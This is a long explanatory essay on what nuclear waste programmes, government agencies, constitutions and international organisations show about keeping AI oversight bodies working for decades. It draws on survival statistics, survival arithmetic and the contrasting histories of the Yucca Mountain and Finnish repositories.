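# What long-lived stewardship institutions teach about sustaining AI oversight for decades

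## What does it take to keep watch over a hazard for decades?

Stewardship means looking after a hazard or an asset for people who come later. Radioactive waste is the usual example because it stays dangerous for far longer than any one person can guard it, but a university endowment or a frozen seed collection also depends on strangers continuing the work. Since 2023, several governments have founded bodies to test or regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI). If those bodies must also work for decades, the older institutions are the closest thing to a record of how such long commitments turn out.

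An ordinary steward answers to an owner, who can dismiss a bad one. In *Institutional Strain and Precarious Values in Meeting Future Nuclear Challenges*, the political scientist Todd La Porte (1998) starts from the dictionary definition of stewardship, managing property or affairs that belong to someone else, and extends it to owners who do not exist yet. This removes the usual check, since people alive in 2126 cannot dismiss an official who cut corners in 2026.

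The US Department of Energy inherited sites contaminated by half a century of making nuclear weapons. According to the National Research Council's *Long-Term Institutional Management of U.S. Department of Energy Legacy Waste Sites* (2000), more than 100 of the department's 144 waste sites will need care after the clean-up ends. Crews can contain the contamination at these sites but can't remove it, and the containment often wears out while the contamination is still dangerous. *Moving from Cleanup to Stewardship*, a conference paper on the department's sites, gives the example of clay caps over landfills, which need repair whenever weather and erosion damage them. High-level nuclear waste is the extreme case. According to Rosa (2006), in *Long-Term Stewardship and Risk Management*, it will need care through more generations than any known civilisation has lasted.

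In 2003 a committee of the US National Academies divided stewardship into seven roles. A steward is a guardian who stops dangerous activities on the site, a watchman who monitors it, a manager of the land, a repairer, an archivist, an educator who renews the neighbours' memory of the hazard, and a trustee who finds the money for everything else. The committee's main complaint was that the department planned clean-up and stewardship separately, so the stewards got whatever the clean-up crews left behind. Regulators had accepted this, approving remedies on the assumption that restrictions on land use and access would work without anyone enforcing them. The committee visited only three sites, and the department asked it to stop gathering information early, so its findings are better evidence of how stewardship goes wrong in planning than of how often it fails in practice.

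### Careers, governments and budgets

La Porte puts the minimum horizon for managing nuclear materials at 50 to 100 years, which is longer than staff stay. The British civil service publishes unusually good figures on turnover, the share of an organisation's staff who leave in a year. The Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026) counts both people who leave the service and those who move to another department, since the old department loses both. On that count, turnover was 12.7% in 2023/24 and 8.9% in 2024/25. Markson (2026), in *Civil Service Statistics*, reports the newest figure as a five-year low of 6.9%, but it covers only people who left the service altogether, so it is not comparable with the earlier two.

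Even at the low rate of 8.9% a year, a department would lose half of its current staff in a little over seven years, and about six in a hundred would remain after thirty, if every official were equally likely to leave. Real departures are less even, and a few officials may stay for a whole career. But some offices lose staff much faster. *Moving on*, an earlier study by the same think tank, the Institute for Government, found that the Treasury and the Cabinet Office were losing a quarter of their staff each year, and that managers across Whitehall stayed in post for less than two years. The health department's turnover passed 50% in 2022/23, when people who had joined for the pandemic went looking for other work. A body that recruits quickly during an emergency may lose those recruits soon afterwards.

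Political drift is a gradual change in what an institution does because governments or their priorities change, whether or not its legal mandate does. The National Academies committee found something like it at the Energy Department, which was still responsible for the sites but had begun to emphasize finishing clean-up faster. The committee could find no statement of how the department would weigh speed against risks to later generations.

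Budget cycles are even shorter. British departments must cut their administration budgets by at least 11% in real terms by 2028-29, and the number of officials who left through voluntary exit schemes quadrupled in a year, to 2,690 in 2025-26. Such savings targets apply to an office regardless of how long its work must continue.

### Institutional constancy

La Porte and Keller (1996) gave the name "institutional constancy" to "faithful adherence to a mission and its operational imperatives" while an organisation's surroundings change. In *Assuring institutional constancy*, they argued that it was becoming a political requirement for anyone who runs a hazardous system in the United States. Their definition allows new technology and new structures if these serve the spirit of the original commitment, so an agency that has rewritten every procedure could still have constancy. It would lose that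 constancy if it quietly stopped inspecting, even if it kept its name and building.

The public demands more constancy when mistakes made now could hurt people far in the future. La Porte's 1998 report describes two further circumstances that increase this demand. The first is that operators of a complex technology know much more about it than the public does, which makes outsiders feel exposed, and a general suspicion of large institutions adds to that feeling. The second is that the results of burying waste well or badly will appear long after the responsible managers have retired or died, so nobody can reward or punish them for the outcome. Citizens therefore can't judge the agency by its results, as they can with most public services, and can only judge how it behaves today and whether it seems likely to keep doing so.

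La Porte and Keller's conditions for constancy are best read as a list of things an outsider could look for. Half concern political will, and half concern the practical capacity to keep a promise, which La Porte calls the infrastructure of constancy. La Porte tested a version of the list at Los Alamos, the US weapons laboratory. The laboratory had long researched plutonium and was taking on a second mission, to rebuild up to 50 plutonium "pits", the cores of nuclear weapons, each year. After interviewing more than 110 people, La Porte scored both missions on each condition, from 0 (absent) to 5 (clearly evident).

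| Condition | Research | Rebuilding pits |
|---|---|---|
| **Political will** | | |
| A formal goal of holding to the spirit of the original agreement | 4 | 2 |
| Senior leaders who state the commitment and call on staff to keep it | 3 | 1 |
| Norms within the institution that support persistence across generations | 3 | 1 |
| Strong pressure from regulators and public "watching" groups | 3 | 3 |
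| **Capacity** | | |
| Administrative and technical means to pursue constancy, with rewards for doing so | 3 | 0 |
| Resources for passing knowledge from one generation of staff to the next | 2 | 0 |
| Support for analysing effects on the future | 3 | 0 |
| Ability to detect and correct early signs of failure | 1 | 2 |

The new mission scored best on outside pressure, and even that score seems generous, since La Porte notes elsewhere in the report that hardly any local group was paying attention to weapons production itself. The mission had almost no capacity. La Porte did not blame the laboratory, because its sponsors had never asked or paid for these things. During the Cold War, "building for the ages" had seemed irrational given the pace of technical change and a capable adversary, reasoning also heard in AI policy.

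La Porte calls the scores subjective and asks readers to treat them as hypotheses. The conditions on the list are plausible, but the Los Alamos exercise measured only whether they were present, not whether organisations that have them keep their promises for longer than organisations that lack them. La Porte concedes that systematic research on that question was scarce. The theory is a good guide to what to look for, but evidence on whether the conditions help has to come from the histories of actual institutions.

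### Mandate, knowledge and money

Most of what La Porte and Keller ask for comes down to maintaining three things at once. An institution needs a mandate and the legal powers to carry it out, knowledge held both in its records and by its staff, and money.

The *1997 Joint Convention on the Safety of Spent Fuel Management*, the main international treaty on radioactive waste, obliges each member state to have a regulator with "adequate authority, competence and financial and human resources". After a disposal site closes, the state must ensure that records of its location, design and contents survive and that money is set aside to continue monitoring and controls. If no licence holder or other responsible party remains, responsibility passes to the state. The money for monitoring and controls must last "for the period deemed necessary", but the treaty sets no number of years.

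Losing any one of the three can make the others ineffective. A regulator with a clear law but no inspectors will find nothing, and a well-funded regulator that has lost its records may fence off the wrong field. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, shows that an institution can last for decades and learn a great deal without having the power to correct the problems it finds. Its inspections have continued for more than five decades, and it changed its methods after Iraq and Libya were found to have run secret programmes, but it cannot compel a government to do anything. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) recounts that in Iran's case, verification could identify violations, yet the ambiguity persisted for more than two decades.

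Four kinds of institution have had to solve some part of this problem:

- Waste agencies store radioactive waste and plan its burial, usually under a separate regulator. They begin with guards and repairs, and most hope to end with a sealed repository that stays safe when nobody is watching.
- Marker projects try to warn people in the distant future about what lies underground. Their designers work with monuments, archives and short summary documents, and cannot assume that the reader will share their language.
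- Endowments invest a sum of money and spend the returns on a fixed purpose, such as a professorship or the upkeep of a building. Trustees are supposed to protect both the fund and the purpose.
- Seed vaults keep frozen duplicates of seeds from working collections around the world. If war, fire or a broken freezer destroys a collection, its owners can grow it again from the copies.

### Why AI oversight might need to last

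AI oversight bodies test, monitor or regulate advanced AI systems. Some examine models for dangerous abilities, and others enforce legal duties on the companies that build them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of these works recommend a single outside body with a clear mandate for audits or incident response, its own technical experts, and the ability to monitor a system from development through use. Existing bodies are young; the US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, was founded in 2023 and has already been renamed.

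Several arguments of uneven strength suggest that AI oversight will be needed for decades. The simplest is that AI will remain in use, and societies still inspect aircraft and reactors long after inventing them. Some of what developers do is also hard to undo. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, other people can keep copies and run them. Hatz's review notes that this risk has no direct nuclear parallel. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that when an organisation stops using an AI system, the system's effects continue, so the duties should too. The most demanding argument comes from people who fear human extinction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sketches a short pause in AI development followed by a long-term moratorium, which people would have to monitor and enforce for as long as it lasted.

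None of this shows how long AI oversight will have to last. AI may be moving so fast that the decisive period will be short and planning for 2076 is a distraction. But even over ten years, an oversight body will probably go through a change of government and, at British rates of turnover, lose about half its staff.

The harder problem for the comparison is that AI, unlike buried waste, does not change slowly and predictably. Physicists can calculate how radioactive a drum of waste will be in a century, but nobody can say with comparable confidence what AI systems will be able to do in three years. An overseer who keeps using the original tests may therefore look for the wrong danger. Hatz found that the speed of AI is among the differences scholars raise most consistently. None of the four problem areas in the review is the care of waste, so there is little earlier work to draw on. Hatz defends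 such comparisons on the grounds that they can be useful even when they fail, because they can show that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

Speed also affects how an overseer learns. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised its rules after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), an essay on how people imagine AI risk, points out that many accounts of an AI catastrophe leave no chance to revise the rules afterward, although most AI failures so far have been visible and correctable. If those accounts are right about the worst case, AI overseers will have to learn what they can from smaller failures and keep staff who remember them.

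## How long can an overseeing institution be expected to last?

An overseer has to survive for years to learn from small failures. Political scientists used to think that government agencies nearly always lasted. Herbert Kaufman tested the idea in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) by comparing the US federal agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. Only 27 of the older group no longer existed. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, put the loss at 15%, or about a third of one per cent a year over the fifty years.

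Kaufman's method missed any agency founded after his first list and abolished before his second, such as one that lasted from 1930 to 1950. He also looked only at agencies inside the executive departments, which may be less likely to be abolished than independent ones. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) avoided both problems by using the US government's manual, which has an appendix of abolished agencies. Of 426 agencies founded between 1946 and 1997, 251 (59%) had ended by the close of 1997. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gives 59%, although Lewis's article prints 62%. The agencies had existed for about 6,500 years in total, so a little under 4% ended in an average year, roughly twelve times the rate in Kaufman's sample.

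An agency's work sometimes continued after the agency ended. Lewis counted an agency as ended if it lost all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, a new Surface Transportation Board took over its remaining duties. Congress also closed the Bureau of Mines that year, and most of its functions were lost for good. According to Boin and colleagues, the bureau dated from the early twentieth century, but closing it took three months, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs. A change of name alone does not count as an ending, so CAISI still survives by Lewis's test.

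Politics explained much of the risk. An agency was about 67% more likely to end in a given year if the sitting president belonged to a different party from the president in office when it was founded. The yearly risk more than tripled if one party had controlled both the White House and the House of Representatives at the founding and the other party now controlled both. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. War also raised the risk, because presidents reorganize the government to fight it.

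In a smaller group of agencies, most of the losses came early. Boin and colleagues traced the 63 federal organisations created in 1933–36, during Franklin Roosevelt's first term, and found that 16 still existed in 2007. More than half had lasted no longer than 12 years. Losses slowed sharply after about 20 years, and nearly a third of the organisations lasted at least 50. The few created by executive or departmental order lasted 8.5 years on average, compared with 36.9 for those created by law. Democrats closed most of the ones that ended, even though Democrats had founded them. One possible reason is that several were Depression relief bodies, which a government of either party may close once the emergency has passed.

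### Constitutions and international organisations

National constitutions differ from agencies, but their drafters also try to bind people who come later, and the historical record is unusually complete. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) identified 792 constitutional systems in independent states since 1789. Of these, 518 had been replaced, 82 had been suspended and 192 were still in force. They estimated that more than half of constitutions last less than 20 years. The summary of their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives almost the same result, with half lasting longer than 19 years.

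*Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (I-CONnect, 2009) includes an extract from the book on how a constitution's risk of failure changes with age. The yearly risk rises to about 27 in 1,000 at year 15, then falls to about 20 in 1,000 by year 50. These numbers do not quite fit the median lifespan of 19 years. If the yearly risk never went above 2.7%, half of all constitutions would last at least 25 years. The curve is therefore better evidence that the risk falls after a dangerous early period than of its exact level.

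International organisations also end more often than their reputation suggests. Between 1815 and 2005, governments founded 561 with at least three member states and a permanent secretariat or headquarters. By 2015, 218 of these (39%) had ceased to exist, after an average of 23 years. A quarter or more of all existing organisations disappeared in the 1930s, and again in the 1940s. Organisations with many members lasted longer, although this may be partly because successful organisations attract members. Major organisations are safer still, and *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 that have died since 1815.

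### Why famous survivors mislead

Some institutions would reach a great age by luck, so long-term planners who study only the survivors can draw the wrong lessons. Suppose that 1,000 identical bodies each face a 2% risk of closure every year. After 200 years, about 18 of them will remain. A historian who studied only those 18 would probably find something they had in common, such as an unusual founding charter or a tradition of long-serving directors, but couldn't tell whether it had helped without also studying the other 982.

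Only 14 of about 900 constitutions have reached the age of 100, according to a paper by Ginsburg and Melton described in The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014). Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions that failed with those that lasted, and found that an easier amendment procedure lowered the risk of failure. Their explanation is that a leader who can adapt the rules has less reason to throw them out. The oldest constitution, the American one, is a poor guide to what usually works. It is notoriously hard to amend, since three-quarters of the states must ratify any change, so studying it alone could suggest that rigidity helps constitutions last. The comparison does not prove that the American constitution would have lasted better with an easier procedure, and judges have adapted it by interpretation instead.

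### Survival without results

All these counts treat an institution as alive if it still exists, even if it no longer does its job. Elkins and colleagues concede that their definition of a constitution's life can miss cases where the document stays in force but no longer has any practical effect. For a steward this is perhaps the worst outcome, because people can see when an inspectorate has been abolished, but one that meets and publishes without inspecting anything can reassure people who ought to be worried.

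Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, tried to measure whether 70 international economic organisations functioned between 1948 and 2013. All of them aimed at least to promote free trade among their members. Gray checked whether each organisation still held meetings, then used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and links such as a common language. Gray classed an organisation as a "zombie" if it was active but its members traded less than the model predicted. About 52% of the organisations were alive and functioning, nearly 38% were zombies and around 10% were dead. Counting every organisation that still existed as a success would have included the zombies.

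The measure is crude. Trade among members can fall short for reasons no secretariat controls, and an organisation may become useful for something else. The Economic Community of West African States made little progress on trade but later built what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping arrangements. Still, a few such cases can't easily account for the size of the zombie group.

Gray's own explanation is that organisations did better when their secretariats could attract good people and had the freedom to carry out policy. The Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, when Guyana was about as prosperous as its neighbours. Guyana later became one of the poorest countries in the hemisphere, and by 2012 consultants were reporting that young professionals stayed just long enough to improve their CVs, while many of the senior staff were past retirement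 age.

Bad performance does not reliably get an institution closed, either. Among British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012, those that missed their targets were no more likely to be closed, while ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created. So an AI overseer's survival or abolition would be weak evidence of whether it was working.

Even a zombie institution may have some value. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, argues that an organisation that keeps meeting through a stagnant period can preserve its legal authority and its memory until political conditions improve. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African economic organisation, stopped meeting in 1994 and met in full again in 2012. Whether a dormant overseer is worth keeping depends on how much the hazard changes while it is dormant. Contaminated groundwater may move only slightly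 in 18 years, but an 18-year gap in AI oversight would be longer than the whole history of today's language models.

### The arithmetic of lasting

If an institution has the same chance *h* of failing in every year, its chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. It survives the first year with probability 1 − *h*, the second year with the same probability if it survived the first, and so on. Small yearly risks add up to large ones:

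| Yearly risk of failure | Survives 10 years | Survives 50 years | Survives 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 4% | 66% | 13% | 2% |

The bottom row is close to the average rate for Lewis's agencies. To have a 90% chance of lasting 50 years, an institution would need a yearly risk of about 0.2%, which is lower than the rate even in Kaufman's sample, which overstates survival.

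The formula assumes that the risk never changes. This seems roughly true of publicly traded companies in North America, about half of which disappear in any ten-year period regardless of age. It is not true of public bodies. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) found that the risk to a US agency peaks about five years after its founding. An AI oversight body founded in 2023 would reach that age in 2028.

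Agencies that have survived their early years face a lower risk on average, but this may not mean that age makes agencies sturdier. Suppose that half of all new agencies are fragile, with a yearly risk of 6%, and the other half are solid, with a risk of 0.5%. At first the average risk is 3.25%. After 20 years most of the fragile agencies have gone, and the average among the survivors is about 1.8%, even though no agency has become safer. About 41% of the agencies reach 50 years, while a constant risk of 3.25% would leave only 19%. The average is therefore a bad forecast for either type, and the founders of a new agency can't be sure which type they have built.

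Stewardship also needs several things to last at once, including the mandate, the knowledge and the money. Suppose each of these three has a 90% chance of surviving any given decade. Each one alone then has about a 59% chance of lasting five decades. If they fail independently, the chance that all three survive is about 73% for one decade (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and about 21% for five.

The three probably don't fail independently, because a government that wants to weaken an agency can narrow its mandate and cut its budget at the same time. If the three always failed together, the chance of keeping all of them for 50 years would be 59%, the same as for one alone. The true chance is probably between 21% and 59% if the 90% figure is right, which is very uncertain. Staff leave when money runs short, so an estimate of how well knowledge lasts in a well-funded agency will be too high for one that loses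 its funding.

The calculation also treats every failure as permanent, though many are not. An institution that runs for 50 years on average before failing, and then takes five years to restore, would be working about 91% of the time. Backups also help. If two independent institutions each have a 2% chance of failing per year, the chance that at least one lasts 50 years without a break is about 60%, compared with 36% for a single institution. Seed collections are duplicated for the same reason.

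These percentages are useful mainly as a check on a common kind of optimism, in which each part of a plan looks safe enough and nobody multiplies the probabilities together. They are not predictions for any particular agency.

### What waste regulators concluded

Most waste agencies would rather not depend on such odds. They hope to replace active control (guards, monitoring and repairs) with passive safety, which comes from rock and engineered barriers.

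US regulations put a number on this preference. The Environmental Protection Agency's 1985 standards for the deep disposal of spent fuel, high-level waste and transuranic waste (material contaminated with plutonium and similar elements) require a safety case that covers 10,000 years. The developer may rely on active control for no more than the first 100 years after disposal. Beyond that, the analysis can't depend on guards, even though they might still be there, and it has to allow for someone drilling into the site by mistake. The standards govern the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in a New Mexico salt bed, but the proposed Yucca Mountain repository in Nevada has its own rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the same 100-year limit for the shallow burial of low-level waste.

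The standards call for active control, including guards, to continue for as long as is practicable, even beyond a century, and require markers and records to warn later generations. The rule only stops a developer from making up for a weak site by promising to watch it forever.

Compared with the findings of the survival studies, 100 years looks generous. An agency with a 2% risk of ending each year would have a 13% chance of lasting 100 years. The best defence of the rule is that the duty can outlive the agency, as the Interstate Commerce Commission's duties did, if a later government still wants to assign it to someone.

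Designers of a deep repository can aim for passive safety, but at most of the Energy Department's old weapons sites the contamination is already in the soil and groundwater, so stewards will have to stay. When the National Research Council studied those sites in 2000, the department had spent about $50 billion on clean-up and expected to spend another $151 billion to $195 billion. Its officials expected stewardship after that to be cheap. The council's committee replied that nobody could estimate the cost of stewardship with any confidence, and that the department had left out the cost to society if stewardship failed, for instance if waste reached an aquifer.

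The committee found "no convincing evidence" that land-use restrictions and similar measures stay reliable over the long term. It advised planners to assume that many of the barriers and stewardship measures will eventually fail, and that much of what scientists currently believe about the waste may turn out to be wrong. Removing contamination is therefore better than fencing it off, other things being equal. Where removal isn't possible, the committee wanted the department to plan for stewardship while the clean-up was under way, revise the plan as evidence came in, and design barriers that later crews could replace.

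A planner who expects an institution to fail will ask what happens next, and may choose an arrangement whose failure would cause harm more slowly or be cheaper to repair over one that works perfectly until it fails. Planners of AI oversight could ask the same question, but so far they have no fallback like the salt bed around buried nuclear waste, because each new model needs people employed to test it.

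### The case for keeping watch

Some critics of burial draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. The Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group, advocates "rolling stewardship". Each generation would keep the waste where people could monitor and retrieve it, repackage it when containers wore out, and formally pass the task and the knowledge to the next. This would continue until somebody found a way to destroy the waste or make it harmless, which might never happen.

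The argument for permanent storage starts from the fact that scientific predictions fail too. A sealed repository depends on predictions about rock, water and metal over thousands of years, and if those are wrong, people may not notice a leak or be able to reach it. The National Research Council committee, which did not advocate permanent storage, reported that contamination at Hanford, the Idaho laboratory and the Nevada Test Site moved in ways scientists had not expected, although they had once thought the geology of all three sites fairly simple. Engineers had also hoped that pumping out and treating polluted groundwater would clean it in a few years, but many sites turned out to need decades or centuries.

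The government had set off nearly 900 nuclear devices underground at the Nevada site. A report for the Energy Department used a computer model to conclude that the public faced no unacceptable risk over the next 30 years, as long as nobody used groundwater within 10 kilometres of the explosions. Outside reviewers found that the report's evidence did not support this conclusion. The model's risk assessment covered only tritium, a short-lived form of hydrogen, and left out materials that last for thousands of years. If everyone had trusted the model and stopped checking, nobody would have found the mistake.

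These examples concern polluted ground, and a repository in rock chosen for the purpose should be easier to predict. They are still evidence against the idea that passive safety avoids human error. The people who choose the rock and run the models can make mistakes, and sealing the site makes those mistakes harder to correct.

The difficulty with rolling stewardship is the number of handovers. If each generation handed over to the next every 20 years and succeeded 99% of the time, which would be a remarkable record, the chance of an unbroken chain would be about 61% after 1,000 years and below 1% after 10,000 years, the period in the American standards. Supporters can answer that later people could find the waste and start again. That is plausible after a budget crisis but less so after a war, and an unattended store on the surface would probably become dangerous long before a deep repository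 did. Rolling stewardship also raises a question of fairness, because people who never used the electricity or the weapons would have to keep paying for the guards.

The disagreement is mostly about whether it would be worse to seal the waste and later find that the geology was misjudged, or to keep it accessible and later find that no one is guarding it. For the first few decades the stewards have the stronger case, since the institutions exist, the waste is hot, and scientists are still learning about the site. Over thousands of years, their case depends on an institution lasting longer than any has so far.

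Several countries have tried to get some of both. French law, for example, requires a deep repository to remain reversible for at least 100 years, so that later governments can change the plan or remove the waste before the site is permanently sealed. That keeps people overseeing the repository for about as long as American regulators are willing to rely on them. It also requires successive governments to keep paying for a project that any one of them could cancel.

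## What kept nuclear waste programmes on course through changes of government?

The US repository project at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, needed successive governments to keep funding it, and in 2010 Barack Obama's administration cancelled it. The administration tried to withdraw the licence application and closed the office that ran the project. Congress has still not repealed the law that makes Yucca Mountain the country's only permitted repository. Finland began planning at about the same time, also intending to bury spent fuel deep in rock, and its government licensed a finished repository in October 2026. Finland also changed governments many times during that period, so elections alone can't explain the difference.

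### How the United States kept a law and lost a programme

In the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Congress made the federal government responsible for disposing of all high-level waste, according to Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026), a briefing on a House committee hearing. The Energy Department was to compare possible sites on scientific grounds, choose two, and start collecting spent fuel from the power companies by 31 January 1998. A small fee on nuclear electricity would cover the cost.

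Five years later, in 1987, Congress ended the comparison by amending the law so that the department would consider only Yucca Mountain. The amendment became known as the "Screw Nevada Bill". Surveys found little trust in the project among local communities, state officials and tribal governments, as Vincent Ialenti recounts in *What America Owes The Nuclear Future*, and scientists raised concerns about earthquakes, volcanoes and groundwater. George W. Bush's administration nevertheless approved the site in 2002. Nevada's governor objected, and Congress overrode the objection. The department applied for a licence in 2008, ten years after it should have started collecting fuel.

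Under pressure from Harry Reid, the Nevada senator who by then led the Senate majority, the Obama administration withdrew the project's funding in 2009. The next year it asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for permission to withdraw the application permanently. The hearing briefing attributes these decisions to policy rather than any technical fault. That summary is one-sided, since many objections were outstanding, but the commission's own review later gave it some support.

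That review continued only because a federal appeals court ordered the commission to resume work in August 2013, after the states of Washington and South Carolina, which hold much of the country's defence waste, sued. In 2015 the review found that the application met the safety requirements, including a reasonable expectation of protecting the public for a million years. The commission would still have to settle about 300 objections before deciding on the licence. The Energy Department has done nothing to restart the process, and Congress has not funded it.

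The mandate survived in nearly every formal sense. The statute named the site, the application was on file, and the regulator had reviewed it favourably. But a court could only make the regulator review the application. It couldn't give the Energy Department a budget or reopen the office the administration had closed.

Since then, each new administration has changed the plan. In 2012 Obama's Blue Ribbon Commission on America's Nuclear Future recommended looking for communities that would volunteer, citing Canada, Finland and Sweden as examples. The department did not launch a "consent-based" search until early 2016, and Donald Trump's first administration shelved it in 2017. Joe Biden's administration revived it in 2021, but only to find sites for interim storage. In early 2025 Trump's second administration replaced the word "consent" with "collaboration". About a year later it invited states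 to host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which would make nuclear fuel, possibly reprocess it, and dispose of the waste.

The old law hinders these newer plans. It forbids permanent disposal of high-level waste anywhere but Yucca Mountain and bars the department from building a central interim store until the commission has licensed a repository. Under Biden the department nevertheless ran a $24 million programme to talk with communities about hosting such stores. Ialenti, who managed it, concedes that the programme could never credibly promise that anyone would build the stores.

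The campuses have the same problem. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026) reports that the department received 28 applications from 26 states. In July 2026 it signed memoranda with five of those states. They agreed to take waste from around the country in return for federal help and jobs, according to KUER's *Utah is a finalist for Energy Department nuclear campus, including waste storage* (2026). In early December the department chose Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma to begin drafting host agreements, according to Patel's *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks* (2026).

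No campus can legally become a permanent repository for high-level waste until Congress changes the 1987 decision. The White House has asked Congress to do so, and Nevada's two senators have drafted a bill to rule out Yucca Mountain permanently, as Portuondo (2026) reports in *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*. But Acharya (2026), in *Congress welcomes Trump's nuclear waste plan*, found that lawmakers of both parties were receptive to the plan but in no hurry to write it into law. Congress last funded Yucca Mountain more than a decade ago.

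David Lewis's finding that agencies are at greater risk when the other party takes the White House fits the 2010 closure, but it doesn't explain why Trump, a Republican, also gave up on Yucca Mountain. He briefly considered reviving the plan, but sided with Nevada after the plan stalled in Congress. The 1987 amendment probably did more lasting damage than any change of party. It gave one state a strong reason to fight, while the 33 states that store commercial spent fuel each had a much weaker reason to push back. It also left the department without a second site when the first one failed.

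The programme has since lost most of its outside reviewers as well. Congress created the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board in 1987 to check the department's scientific work. The board still exists in law, as the repository does, but according to Ialenti, the cuts of 2025 left it with a single member.

### Finland's licence

Finland's programme has lasted for more than 40 years. The company Posiva does the work, and its owners, the power producers TVO and Fortum, are responsible for its finances, as Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026) explains. The nuclear regulator, STUK, judges whether the repository is safe, and the government can license it only if STUK's opinion is positive. Each stage needs a decision of this kind before the next can begin, an approach that researchers call stepwise.

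The last of these steps took much longer than planned. Posiva applied for its operating licence in December 2021 and hoped to have it by March 2024. The ministry asked STUK for an opinion by the end of 2023, then extended the deadline several times, eventually to June 2026. From August 2024 to January 2025, Posiva held a full rehearsal at the plant that seals the fuel into canisters. Tu.no's *Snart klar* (2026) cites Swedish regulators as saying the rehearsal showed that the plant needed improvements. STUK approved the facility on 4 August 2026. STUK and its outside experts had spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026).

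This delay is some of the best evidence that the Finnish arrangement works. The regulator held up a national project for more than two years, and this did not reopen the debate over whether Finland should have a repository. In the United States, each delay gave the next administration a chance to start again.

The government granted the licence on 22 October 2026, but Posiva has not buried any spent fuel yet. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that STUK must inspect the facility again before it opens and Posiva has given no start date. The licence allows Posiva to dispose of up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in spent fuel, or about 3,300 canisters. Disposing of that many would take 55 years even at the planned maximum of 60 canisters a year, but the licence expires at the end of 2070, so a later government will have to renew it.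 Posiva expects to continue until the 2120s.

Finland has shown that a country can keep to a plan for four decades, but most of the work is still ahead. The licence requires Posiva to reassess the repository's safety within ten years and to keep the essential data ready for the Finnish state, which will become responsible for the fuel when the repository closes. For a century, the companies will do the work under state supervision. After that the state will need an institution of its own, although by then the fuel should be contained mostly by the rock and the copper canisters.

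In Finland, local consent came early and had legal force. The repository is in Eurajoki, a municipality that had a binding right to refuse it, and communities could drop out at each stage of the search. Nevada could object too, but Congress could override it. Eurajoki also had a strong financial reason to agree. Ialenti reports that within ten years of the site being chosen, nuclear facilities, including the reactors as well as the repository, provided about 90% of the municipality's property tax and a third of all its tax revenue. A council that depends on one industry for a third of its taxes is less free to refuse than its legal right suggests, although it may also be a more reliable partner.

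### Sweden's slower version

Sweden also leaves the work to SKB, a company owned by the nuclear industry. SKB chose Forsmark for its spent-fuel repository in 2009 and began construction only in 2025. Forsmark has had a separate repository for short-lived waste since 1988, and news reports sometimes confuse the two.

The Swedish programme's early efforts met angry protests. Members of Britain's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management visited in September 2026, and their account appears in nuclear-news' *UK's Committee on Radioactive Waste Managemen (CoRWM) visit to Sweden's radioactive waste facilities* (2026). Their hosts at SKB told them that by the late 1980s the industry knew it could find suitable rock all over the country but had not yet learned that "you can't just turn up with a digger". This history comes from the company itself, but a company has little reason to invent past mistakes.

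Sweden also makes each government review the programme. The industry regularly submits its research plans for government approval, and the latest round was approved in June 2026 (Regeringskansliet, *Regeringen godkänner fortsatt program för slutförvar*, 2026). These reviews give ministers a chance to interfere, but they also mean that a new minister soon has to learn what the programme is for. Sweden has even let campaign groups use its waste fund to pay for their own research, so some of the people best placed to find mistakes can afford to look for them.

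### Ten countries compared

Two successes and one failure are weak evidence for general rules. The broadest recent comparison, *Effective and democratic long-term radioactive waste governance* (Dekker and van Est, 2025), compares how ten European countries organise decisions, public participation, knowledge and money. For each of these four areas, it covers a country's procedures, the principles it has adopted, and the institutions that carry them out. It draws mainly on a 2023 book of country studies initiated by the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch research institute, with gaps filled from academic papers and advisory reports. The Dutch infrastructure ministry paid for the work.

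Their main finding is that all ten countries have moved to a stepwise approach with public participation, usually after protests stopped an earlier plan that experts and officials had drawn up alone. They consider this approach promising and recommend that countries commit to the steps in law or policy, define who is responsible for what, and review the funding regularly. They also warn that there is "no universal blueprint", because a method's success depends on a country's history and politics.

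The ten countries were at very different stages in 2025:

| Country | Who leads the work | Stage in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Nuclear industry | Preparing to open |
| Sweden | Nuclear industry | Site chosen |
| Switzerland | Industry and government | Site chosen |
| France | Public body | Site chosen |
| Germany | Public body | Looking for a site |
| United Kingdom | Public body | Looking for a site |
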